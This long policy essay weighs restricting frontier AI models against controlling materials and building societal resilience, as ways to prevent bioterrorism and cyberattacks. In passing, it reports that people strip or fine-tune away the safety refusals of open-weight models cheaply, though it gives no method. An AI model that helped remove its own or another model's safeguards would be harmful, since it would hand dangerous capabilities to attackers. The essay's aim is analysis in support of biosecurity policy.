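# Restricting access to frontier AI models as a way to limit access to asymmetric weapons

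## Asymmetric weapons and the points at which access can be controlled

An asymmetric weapon is affordable for a small group, can do harm far beyond its cost, and is expensive to defend against. An engineered pathogen is the standard example, because a contagious disease keeps doing damage after the attacker stops spending money. Governments usually limit access to dangerous weapons by controlling what goes into them. This is hard with pathogens because the materials are cheap, and hospitals, universities and drug companies buy them every day. Some people in AI policy therefore look instead to controlling frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If would-be attackers mainly lack expertise, and only a few models can supply it, a government might find the models easier to control than the materials. One version of this idea is a three-part nonproliferation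 proposal modeled on the rules for nuclear weapons.

AI developers, in reports on their own models, and the risk teams at the British and American government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In biology, the concern is still largely about future AI. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the policy institute RAND, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

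### Four kinds of weapon

Nuclear weapons do not meet the definition, because no small group can afford one, but they are the usual model for thinking about control. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large plants, years of work and a state's budget. Satellites can spot the plants, and inspectors can visit them. A group with a flawless design still cannot build a bomb without fissile material, so even a very good AI adviser would be of little help.

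Chemical weapons are easier for a small group to acquire. The main obstacle is obtaining precursors, the chemicals used to make the agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare work with listed precursors and admit inspectors, and many governments require licenses to export them. In 1995, two years before the treaty took effect, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained chemists, released sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Because a chemical agent does not multiply, killing far more people requires far more material, and larger purchases are easier to notice.

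A pathogen multiplies, so an attacker can start from a small amount, and much of the equipment is standard in biology laboratories. Skill and knowledge are therefore the main limits on a small group. However, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from over 100 specialists, reports that some experts still consider equipment, regulated materials and the difficulty of the procedures serious obstacles for a novice. Defence costs more than attack. According to the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (Casey Aveggio and colleagues, 2025) concluded that biology currently favours the attacker.

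A cyberattack requires no special materials, only skill, software and a network connection, and AI can now supply much of the skill and software. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), AI agents, which are models that can operate a computer as well as answer questions, can find weaknesses, write code to exploit them and carry out an intrusion with little human involvement. In a biological attack, by contrast, a model can mostly just give advice, and a person still has to do the laboratory work. Because controls on materials can do almost nothing to prevent cyberattacks, the model is a more important place to intervene.

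### The path to a biological attack

How much a model could matter to a biological attack depends on the step at which the attacker would otherwise fail. The attacker must form the intent, plan the attack by choosing an agent and a way of using it, acquire the materials, produce the agent in a usable form, and release it before anyone intervenes. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) divides this process more finely, into seven steps.

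*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quantifies the same idea. The expected harm in a year depends on three quantities: the number of attempted attacks (N), the probability that an attempt succeeds (P), and the harm a successful attack does (H).

Expected harm = N × P × H

Because an attacker must pass every stage, P is itself a product. If p₁ is the chance of passing the first stage, p₂ the chance of passing the second after passing the first, and so on through k stages, then

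P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a group that already intends an attack has a 25% chance of getting the planning right, a 10% chance of acquiring what it needs, a 2% chance of producing the agent and a 20% chance of releasing it effectively. Its overall chance of success is 1 in 10,000. A model that made the planning perfect would raise this to 4 in 10,000, which is the most that help with planning alone could achieve. If the model could also coach the group through production, and raised that chance from 2% to 20%, the overall chance would be 40 in 10,000.

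*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cautiously concludes that even very large help with information may not raise P much while the physical stages stay so unlikely to succeed. That is right in absolute terms, but when H is a pandemic, a fourfold rise in a tiny chance of millions of deaths is still a large expected loss. N can also change, because *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that easier planning affects how many people try as well as how many succeed. Both papers expect the line between information and physical work to blur as AI systems gain access to laboratory robots, automated DNA synthesis and purchasing platforms.

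A state can intervene on this path by acting on the materials and people involved, or on the AI model that might advise the attacker. For materials and people, it can, for instance, have DNA suppliers check their orders, control who works with dangerous pathogens, or investigate a group that shows intent. Material controls work on acquisition and production whether or not the attacker has used AI. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats two of the stages as a choice among several routes, and when an attacker can switch routes, closing one lowers the chance of success by less than it would if there were no alternative. Controls on the model can work at any stage, but only if the attacker needs advice there.

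Few specialists would rely only on controls on AI models or only on controls on physical materials. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for work on filtering weapons-relevant material out of training data, removing dangerous knowledge from models before public release, and screening DNA orders worldwide.

### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

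A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with some software that runs it. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds to anything a user types. Producing the weights of a frontier model takes a data centre full of specialised chips and a great deal of money, but copying them takes only a file transfer. This difference accounts for most of the difficulty of controlling models.

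The weights of a hosted model stay on computers run by the developer or a partner. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet, without getting a copy of the weights. The operator can therefore see what users ask, refuse some requests, close an account, or switch the model off for everyone. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in a counterterrorism journal, cites Anthropic's Fable 5 as an example of a model that the company can withdraw access to when a government sees a security problem. The company can also block individual users. In September 2026, it blocked scientists whose use of its Claude models could, it said, have supported weapons development, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

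The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file, and anyone with enough computing power can download, run and change it. Guerra, in her interview with RAND, calls such models a central part of AI research and points out that they let organisations work without depending on an outside company. But once the file is published, the developer can no longer control its use, because it cannot see what people do with copies on private machines and cannot delete those copies. Deleting the original would not help much either, because copies spread fast. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) counts more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main public library for them, and finds that in July 2025 five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the same library already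 holds thousands of versions from which people have deliberately stripped the safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help.

A developer can offer the same model both online and as downloadable weights, and can decide on each separately. DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, published a risk framework in December 2026 that sets conditions for future releases, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Under the framework, approval to offer a model online does not extend to publishing its weights, so a model could be available online but never for download. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that an online service's filters do not necessarily accompany a downloaded copy, so DeepSeek plans to test candidates for download with those filters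 off. The framework is a company's promise about its own conduct and does not itself restrict any particular model.

Biological design tools are a separate family of specialised models, trained on biological data, that predict or propose proteins or genetic sequences. Drug companies keep many of theirs private, and Guerra told Axios that she worried more about the open ones, including those from universities.

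### Ways to restrict a model

Access can be controlled before a model exists by restricting chips. Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* describes two methods: export controls, such as those the United States placed on AI hardware bound for China, and rules that require cloud companies to check who rents their machines. Chip controls work much better for general models, whose abilities grow with computing power, than for biological design tools. A fairly lightweight model built on detailed genetic data can already design new viruses that infect bacteria, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out, and this does not require a giant data centre.

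Once a model exists, its developer can withhold it. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed whether to do so with their most capable unreleased systems, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, which draws on reporting by Axios. Withholding a model only works if nobody steals its weights, so the developer also has to secure them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers, and expect some remedies, such as securing the supply of hardware, to take years.

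A developer that does offer the model can vet its users or filter its answers. Vetted users get abilities that the public does not, an arrangement the industry calls trusted access. Hindustan Times reports that Google DeepMind, for instance, plans to give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab trusted access to its frontier Gemini models. Filters are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Developers also train models to refuse. A filter protects only the hosted service it runs on. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they remain in a downloaded copy, but whoever downloads it can train them away. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found this cheap and fairly trivial.

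Export licensing requires a company to get its government's permission before it sends a listed item abroad. The item could be a chip, a file of weights or, in a stricter scheme, a foreign customer's use of a hosted model. Licensing can keep secret weights in the country, but it does very little about weights that anyone can already download.

### What makes a restriction practical

Whether access controls are practical depends on how many actors they must bind, how much risk they remove, how long they last, and how much they hinder legitimate work.

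The number of actors is small if one counts only the companies that host frontier models, but much larger if one includes developers of open-weight models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper recommends for such models, and most met none. There are even more biological tools, and Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 of them in which only 3% had any safeguard. Most of these developers are nowhere near a dangerous level of ability, so only those who could publish a model above that level matter here. All of them have to comply, because a single public release gives the ability to everybody.

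How much risk a restriction removes depends on what the attacker would do otherwise. Refusing a question achieves little if a search engine or last year's open-weight model can answer it equally well. Bengio and colleagues call the risk added by a new release its marginal risk, and warn that a series of releases can add up to a large increase even if each adds an acceptable amount. The reduction also depends on who the attacker is. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not, by themselves, slow a state with a weapons programme.

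Most restrictions on models delay access only until another developer publishes a model with the same abilities or someone steals the weights. Their value depends on what governments and health services do in the meantime. Publishing a model too soon is a worse mistake than withholding it too long, because a company can release a withheld model later but cannot recall a published one.

Restrictions meant to prevent misuse can also block legitimate use, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask much the same question, and a measure that removes an ability from everyone also takes it from the researcher. They therefore prefer, where possible, measures that limit the harm from misuse or punish it afterwards. They think restrictions on the ability itself become justified as the possible harm grows, as other measures prove too weak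 alone, and as developers learn to target the restrictions narrowly. Their conditions don't cover how many developers must take part or how long the restriction will hold, so a plan could meet them all and still fail because one company abroad published its model's weights.

Guerra prefers to limit the burden of restricting access through managed access, modeled on the schemes that let approved researchers use human genome data without making it public. Vetting reduces the burden but also shifts some of it to researchers whose identities are harder to verify. A scientist at a large university can prove who she is in an afternoon, but one at a new company, or in a country whose institutions the developer does not know, may wait much longer for the same tool.

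## The case for controlling the models

Small groups have rarely managed to kill on a large scale. People who want governments to control frontier models think this is mainly because such groups lack knowledge, which AI could give them. Their case has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Small groups that want a cheap weapon, such as an engineered pathogen, mostly lack expertise, not money or materials.
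2. A capable enough AI model can supply that expertise.
3. The materials are too common, and have too many ordinary uses, for governments to police them well.
4. Only a few developers can build the most capable models.
5. Nobody can recall a model's weights after someone has published or stolen them.
6. Governments should therefore put their controls on the model, and do it early, before the ability spreads.

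*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) is the best-known policy proposal of this kind. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Felix Choussat argues for the premises at more length in a series of essays that begins with *AI and Cheap Weapons* and treats GPT-5, released in August 2025, as a current model. Choussat now works at Hendrycks's centre, according to his AI Frontiers author page, *Felix Choussat*, so the two works are not fully independent.

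### Expertise and materials

*AI and Cheap Weapons* separates weapons that are expensive because of their materials, such as nuclear bombs, from weapons that are expensive because few people know how to make them. It puts biological weapons in the second group and claims that a non-state group could afford the costs other than expertise.

The main evidence comes from Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, which also tried to make biological weapons. It had plenty of money and grew the bacteria it acquired, but it could not tell dangerous strains from harmless ones, and its biological attacks failed. Between 1999 and 2001, Al-Qaeda built a laboratory to work on anthrax, but it also lacked the technical understanding to get far before the American invasion of Afghanistan ended the project.

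The essay blames a lack of understanding for Aum's weak sarin as well as its failed biological weapons. That is right about the biological weapons, but one of the essay's footnotes suggests that fear of the police weakened the sarin. The cult had earlier produced military-grade sarin. After a spill, its leaders destroyed the plant because they feared that the police would find it. A few days before the attack, a backup laboratory made the poor batch used in the subway. Ordinary enforcement therefore saved lives in a case that the essay uses to show that expertise is what matters. The essay also says that better technical help would have made the cult's weapons "many orders of magnitude more lethal", but it gives no estimate to support this.

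The premise about materials is stronger for some weapons than for others. *AI and Cheap Weapons* compares the problem to synthetic drugs. Police find fentanyl and methamphetamine harder to suppress than heroin because their ingredients are common industrial chemicals that buyers can quietly get in bulk. Some ingredients of nerve agents, by contrast, have no commercial use, and governments control them tightly. The essay warns that a model that is good at chemistry could get around those controls, either by starting from unrestricted chemicals or by designing new agents. If so, capable models would make material controls less effective over time.

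*AI and Cheap Weapons* also explains why its argument applies to general-purpose models. A model meant to help medical researchers study viruses may learn what an attacker needs to know, and a model trained to find security flaws for a company can also find them for a criminal. A ban on weapons software would miss both models because neither was built as a weapon.

### The three levers

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats rival powers and terrorists as separate problems. It proposes deterring rivals from seeking a monopoly on advanced AI by making them expect other states to sabotage the attempt. Its nonproliferation policy is aimed at terrorists. All governments, even those that distrust each other, have an interest in keeping dangerous abilities away from terrorists. This policy could succeed even if the United States and China both built extremely dangerous models, as long as no small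 group obtained one.

The paper offers three levers, each with a precedent in the control of weapons:

- **Compute security** means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping smugglers from delivering them to hostile groups. Governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories and use chips that can report their location. The precedent is the control of inputs to weapons of mass destruction, such as fissile material.
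- **Information security** means protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft. The precedent is the protection of other sensitive information.
- **AI safeguards** are technical measures with which companies detect and block malicious use. The precedent is synthesis screening, in which DNA suppliers check orders and refuse those for known pathogens.

Compute security affects terrorists only indirectly. A terrorist cell is not going to train a frontier model, and running a finished one takes far fewer chips than training it. Chip controls help mainly by limiting how many developers a cell could get a model from. Information security and safeguards act more directly, because they stop the cell from stealing the weights or getting dangerous answers from a hosted service.

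Even together, the levers don't stop a developer from giving its model away. A company could buy its chips legally, protect its weights from thieves for a year and then publish them for anyone to download. The plan also needs a rule about which weights a company may publish, and every country with a capable developer would have to adopt it. The shared interest in stopping terrorists might make such an agreement possible, but a government could share that interest and still think its own companies' models are safe to release.

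Synthesis screening, the precedent for safeguards, also raises a problem for the wider argument because it is a control on materials. If it works well enough for AI companies to copy, then at least one important material is not too common to police.

### Proliferation by default

In his second essay, Choussat predicts that dangerous abilities will spread beyond a few developers unless governments intervene, an outcome he calls "proliferation by default". His main reason is that training a model to any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, so developers who could not afford to train a dangerous model when it first appeared can afford to later.

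Each new developer also gives thieves another target, and may itself be careless or believe in publishing models on principle. Choussat imagines a startup in 2035 that raises $110 million to train an AI biologist for drug discovery. It follows the law, hires security consultants and trains its staff, but decides against moving to an isolated data centre because that would take months. Hackers then trick an executive into giving up a login, copy the weights and sell them. After a few months of resale, a buyer posts them online for anyone to run.

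In 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put the weights online for anyone to download. Stolen software can do damage long after its owner learns of the theft. In 2017 hackers published an intrusion tool taken from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. The agency had warned Microsoft, which issued a fix, but Russian hackers still used the tool that year in an attack that Choussat says did more than $10 billion in damage. A leaked model that gave good advice on pathogens would be harder to counter, because no company can fix the human immune system the way Microsoft fixed its software.

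Choussat nevertheless thinks that governments will have some time to act, because the richest developers will get new abilities first. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 1,000 chips to train, and a better training method reduces this to 100. Smaller companies can now train that model, but a company with 1,000 chips has 900 to spare and can use them to build something more capable than anyone has built before. Until others catch up, governments can find out how dangerous the new abilities are and how strict the rules need to be.

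Governments can lengthen this window with export controls on chips and better security for weights. Companies can help by keeping their training methods secret, as the leading ones mostly do already for commercial reasons. But Choussat says these measures only gain time. Researchers elsewhere will find similar methods, a country cut off from foreign chips will try to make its own, and securing a model's weights does little to stop someone who can train an equivalent model.

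He thinks that closing the window for good would require some group of states to stop other people from building such models. He suggests that the United States and China could jointly control the supply of AI hardware and deny the most dangerous systems to everyone else. This would be a much bigger undertaking than tracking chips and guarding files. He expects the two countries to cooperate, since neither wants terrorists to have weapons of mass destruction, but he is less sure that officials will understand the danger in time. Helen Toner, a critic of nonproliferation, accepts that the ability will take time to spread but thinks society should use that time to prepare.

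Whether the claim that only a few developers matter is true therefore depends on when it is made. Sarah Kreps argued nearly the opposite in a 2021 paper for Brookings. She thought AI was a greater threat than nuclear weapons in this respect because it was easier to acquire, took less capital and specialised science to develop, and was already partly open source. She was writing about AI in general, including simple programs that anyone could adapt, so her argument does not refute a claim about frontier models, but it does apply once an ability no longer needs a frontier model. There may always be only a few companies at the frontier, but the number that can reach any fixed level of ability keeps growing.

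### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this worry in its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or a mixed blessing, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that at some level of technological development, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

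Three features of the present world would make a black ball dangerous. States cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to make countries cooperate on shared problems. And human motives vary so much that a few people would use a weapon of mass destruction even if doing so greatly harmed them.

Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". The first atomic bombs took an enormous industrial project, but nobody could be sure they would need one until physicists worked out the details. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with ordinary materials. Deterrence would not solve the problem, because it takes only one person who does not care about the consequences. If one person in ten million were willing to do it, there would be 800 such people in a world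 of eight billion. As a real example of the same kind, he suggests do-it-yourself biology tools that let anyone with basic training in biology kill millions.

Bostrom thought that a world in this position might need extremely effective preventive policing, able to catch almost anyone who starts preparing an attack. In his most extreme version, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and human officers check what it flags. He knew how badly a government could abuse such a system. He described it to show how much a black ball might require, and did not recommend building it today.

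Controlling models is attractive partly because, if expertise is what attackers lack and only a few companies can supply it, a state can supervise those companies instead of watching every home and laboratory. Choussat, who thinks the hypothesis is probably correct, gives AI nonproliferation as an example of global preventive policing. It would be far milder than the wearable cameras, but it would still involve surveillance, because a company that screens for dangerous requests has to examine what its ordinary customers type.

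The "easy nukes" thought experiment only partly fits the case for model controls. In it, the method is simple enough to pass from person to person, so controlling whoever knew it first would soon stop working. Controls on models can help only if a small group could make the weapons with expert help but not without it. Even if some technology is a black ball, it does not follow that AI-assisted biology is one, or that the AI model is the best place to intervene.

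### When restricting an ability is warranted

Anderljung and Hazell ask when it is right to restrict what an AI system can do. They divide misuse into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain: someone gains access to an ability, uses it to do harm, and then faces consequences while the victims get help. Society can act at each stage. With fake pornographic images of real people, for instance, a developer can stop its system from making them, a social network can stop them from spreading, and a court can punish whoever made them.

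Measures at the start of the chain tend to block harmless uses along with harmful ones. A model that refuses to write anything about violence will turn away a novelist as well as someone who wants to threaten a neighbour. Anderljung and Hazell would therefore restrict the ability itself mainly where some or all of three conditions hold: the harm is large, later measures are too weak alone, and developers can target the restriction narrowly.

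Engineered pathogens clearly meet the condition about harm and come close to meeting the one about later measures. Punishment cannot undo a pandemic, and the threat of prison does little to deter an attacker who expects to die. Vaccines and outbreak detection can limit the damage but may come too late for many people. The condition about targeting is the most doubtful of the three, because it requires telling an attacker from a researcher who asks about the same virus. Anderljung and Hazell suggest watching for users who repeatedly produce harmful content and limiting their access, which leaves nearly everyone else unaffected. This approach suits spam or abusive images but is less suited to pathogens, since one or two good answers might be enough to do serious harm.

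These conditions support adding restrictions on models to governments' other measures, but they do not show that such restrictions would work better than controls on the weapon itself. A government could accept all three conditions and still spend most of its money on screening DNA orders.

### Useful, or more workable?

The premises at the start of this section are often used to support two conclusions. One is that controlling models would reduce the risk of an attack with acceptable downsides. The other, which is a stronger claim and needs more support, is that controlling models is more workable than controlling the weapon's materials and policing the people trying to build it.

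| Condition | Needed for "useful"? | Needed for "more workable"? |
|---|---|---|
| Some attackers fail because they lack expertise | Yes | Yes |
| Models supply expertise that these attackers could not get elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Controls keep that help from most attackers | For long enough to matter | For as long as material controls would have worked |
| Legitimate users bear an acceptable burden | Yes | Yes, and it must compare well with the burden of material controls |
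| Enforcement against the weapon works poorly | No | Yes |

Whether model controls are useful does not depend on how hard it is to police materials. Even if every DNA supplier screened its orders perfectly, a government might want a second barrier in case an attacker found a way around the first. The case for controls also does not strictly depend on the fact that nobody can recall released weights. That fact is a reason to act before a release, but it matters only if the model is worth controlling.

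The difficulty of policing materials is necessary for the stronger conclusion but not enough, because models could be just as hard to police. Choussat's *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* (July 2026) describes a weapon for which controlling materials and controlling models both look like poor options. Small autonomous drones use parts from ordinary consumer products, and sanctions have failed to keep such parts from Russia. Choussat sees no clear point at which governments could intervene in the drones' development, since any state can say that its drones are for civilian or ordinary military use. Restricting frontier models would help little, because the necessary technology already exists or very nearly does. He adds that nonproliferation can work only before a threat is realised, and that for drones this period may be almost over.

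For pathogens the comparison depends heavily on how long the model controls last. Take again the invented group whose chance of success is 1 in 10,000 without AI, and 40 in 10,000 with a model that perfects its planning and coaches it through production. Suppose that a similar group makes one attempt each year, and that model controls keep this help from nine groups in ten. The average chance of success is then

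0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.9 in 10,000.

If a government instead leaves models unrestricted and halves each group's chance of acquiring materials, the figure falls only to 20 in 10,000. Controlling the models is about four times as effective in that year.

Now suppose that after a year somebody publishes an equally capable model and every group can use it. Over ten years the average chance of success under model controls is

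(1 × 4.9 + 9 × 40) ÷ 10 = 36.5 in 10,000.

The average under material controls is still 20. With these figures, the model controls would have to last almost six of the ten years to do better. The break-even point depends on the figures, but a control that works very well for a short time can easily do worse overall than a mediocre one that lasts.

The example favors material controls by assuming that they stay equally effective for all ten years. If capable models help attackers find substitutes for restricted materials, as *AI and Cheap Weapons* expects for chemical weapons, material controls will weaken once such models are public. Even a government that wanted to rely on material controls would then have a reason to delay the release of those models.

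## The case against nonproliferation and for preparing society

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner agrees with advocates of controlling models that advanced AI could help people carry out catastrophic attacks and that society cannot reliably stop such attacks today. But she doubts that a strict nonproliferation regime is the only way to manage the danger, or a good one. She expects such a regime to become more intrusive and less effective the longer it lasts.

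### Why a fixed ban has to keep growing

Her argument starts from two cost trends. The best model costs more to train every year, because the leading developers keep using more chips. But any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper to match, as Choussat also argues. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an early large language model. The computing needed to train it cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

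Toner therefore distinguishes between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever AI is most advanced at the time. For example, a government that wants to know how fast companies are approaching human-level AI can watch the few companies with enormous data centres. A fixed-capability target is a specific level of ability, such as being able to help a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage. That ability stays dangerous long after it is no longer advanced, so a government has to restrict everyone who can build a model with it, and the number who can grows every year.

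Toner illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about nuclear weapons. Suppose advances in nuclear technology kept reducing how much uranium a small bomb needed and how enriched it had to be. At first governments could manage by tracking large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspectors would intrude on more people each year and still miss more of the bombs. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but she says that in AI, something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

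AI is harder to contain than the comparison suggests in one way, because a developer who publishes a model's weights gives them to everyone, whereas a landowner who extracted enough uranium would have a bomb only for himself. It is easier to contain in another, because skilled developers are less common than soil. Training a capable model still takes engineers, data and a reason to spend the money, so the number of developers a government must watch probably grows much more slowly than the number of people who own a gaming chip.

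Toner's distinction also affects which controls make sense. She considers export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier model may need. If she is right, the compute security in *Superintelligence Strategy* would do more to slow a rival state than to stop terrorists.

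### The adaptation buffer

Some supporters of open-source AI argue only that governments should not attempt a ban, because it would be draconian and would fail. Toner replies that rejecting a ban does nothing about the danger, because the models would still spread. She proposes that governments treat the time between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer. During that time, governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

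For biology, Toner suggests screening purchases of DNA and other key materials, stockpiling protective equipment, and expanding outbreak detection. She would also fund medicines that work against many pathogens, such as broad-spectrum antivirals or a universal flu vaccine, and build the capacity to produce vaccines quickly. For cyber defence, governments would warn the operators of power grids and other infrastructure about what is coming and help them rework their security. They would also pay for defensive tools built on the best available models, so that new abilities reach widely used security software before they reach attackers, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these measures only as a sketch.

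There are two ways to lengthen the buffer, and she supports both. One is to delay the spread of a dangerous ability. She values the existing pattern in which companies keep their most advanced models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. The other is to recognise the ability earlier, for example through trials in which companies measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a weapon.

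By Toner's account, one buffer had already opened in 2025. OpenAI had reported that its Deep Research system was close to being able to help novices make known pathogens, and she considered this a clear enough warning to start work. If a buffer lasts the couple of years she mentions, most of this one has passed. But Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that efforts to build resilience to AI were uneven and largely untested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published that August, still described government preparation for AI-enabled terrorism as work for the coming months.

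Toner admits her plan could fail. A new technique might make existing public models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. Infrastructure operators might be very hard to reform. And if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption, international turmoil and perhaps a loss of control over AI, she is pessimistic about how society would cope. She still thinks governments would do better to use whatever time they get to prepare than to concentrate on restricting access.

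### Resilience and extraordinary intervention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further than Toner and tell policymakers to reject nonproliferation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt new tools. Their argument about misuse depends instead on where defences work best and on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, since, as they later pointed out, an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

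They think defences work best outside the model, at the points where an attacker has to act in the world. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to get someone's password. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a thief. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud regardless of who or what wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent would be checks on what people buy.

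Phishing is a favourable example because each mistake does little harm. A company that loses an account can improve its filter the next day, and companies have been doing this for decades. Society can't rely on repeated failures to improve its defences against engineered pandemics, because each failure could be catastrophic.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and that whatever protects against it now will also work against attackers who use AI. They are right that these protections would help, but that doesn't show how much danger would remain. In the invented example, the group's chance of success was 1 in 10,000 without AI and 40 in 10,000 with a capable model. Halving its chance of acquiring materials would halve both figures, but the group with the model would still be twenty times as likely to succeed as it was without AI and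 before the new controls.

They developed the case against restrictions in a 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson had praised their account of AI and then asked what would follow if it was wrong. They understood him to support "extraordinary" government action, including bans on products that officials consider too dangerous, and they gave that word a definition. Intervention is more extraordinary when it

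- restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, especially if a less restrictive measure would also work;
- limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse;
- bypasses the normal democratic process, for instance through an emergency declaration.

A measure need not have all three features to count, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor rank voluntary testing before release low on this scale and call export controls on chips a modest step. Licensing models and restricting open weights would rank much higher. They suspect that a government serious about nonproliferation would eventually adopt these stronger measures, because the milder ones would not be enough.

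Opponents of nonproliferation argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Even with that bottleneck, nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The techniques for building AI are well known, and opponents think other states can match the frontier within months. Chips are a physical bottleneck for training a model but not for copying one. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier.

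Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or limit the travel of AI researchers. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to put any description of bomb-making on the internet. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later gave up those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. These cases show how a government can overreach when it fears a new technology, but neither bomb recipes nor encryption could have helped one person start a pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention that the United States did accept a lasting expansion of government surveillance after dynamite came into use.

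Critics of nonproliferation argue that even a regime that worked for a time could leave society more fragile. If everyone relied on a few companies' models, one flaw would affect all the products built on them, as happened in the 2000s when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows. A single leak or a cheaper training method could suddenly end the restriction, and the damage would be worse if the government had neglected other preparations in the meantime.

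Their main policy is instead resilience, which covers preventing attacks as well as limiting and recovering from the damage. They expect most of the measures they recommend, such as early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government, to help however AI develops. They also want wide access to powerful models, including open-weight ones, so that defenders everywhere can use them. They concede that wide access could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Once a model's weights are public, however, a government could change course only for future models.

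### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues make the idea of resilience more specific by sorting measures by where they act in a chain of events. A developer creates an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Some measures act on the first two steps by changing which models exist or who can use them. Adaptation takes the models and their spread as given and acts on the last three steps. They compare this to climate policy, in which countries both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

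One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. The group's target could be an electricity grid, since hackers have already cut the power in Ukrainian cities without AI.

**Avoidance** makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt. Governments can agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders. They can also get better at finding intruders who are inside the grid's computers but have not yet acted.

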